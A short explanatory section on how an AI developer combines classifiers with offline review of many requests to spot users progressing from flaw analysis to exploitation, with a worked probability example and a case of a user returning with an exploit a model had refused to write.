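### Monitoring across requests

Anthropic uses offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. A single request may contain only a question about a flaw, but a developer who reviews many requests together can see whether a user is moving from analysis to a proof of concept and then to an attempt to break into a system. The developer can also see whether several accounts are working on the same target, or whether a customer approved for defensive work ever fixes any flaws.

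Weak signals become useful in combination. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and a certain kind of request is three times as common among attackers as among other users. After one such request, the chance that the user is an attacker is only 0.3%. After five, if each is independent evidence, the odds are 3⁵ (243) to 999, a chance of about 20%. That is too low to justify a ban but high enough for a person to review the account.

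Monitoring can't cover work that an attacker does on a private copy of an open-weight model, but it may reveal that some work happened elsewhere. Suppose a model analyses a flaw for a user but refuses to write the exploit, and a week later the user returns with a finished exploit and asks for help with the next stage. A classifier applied only to the new request can't take the earlier refusal into account, but a developer who reviews both requests can ask who the user is and whether the target's owner has agreed to the test.
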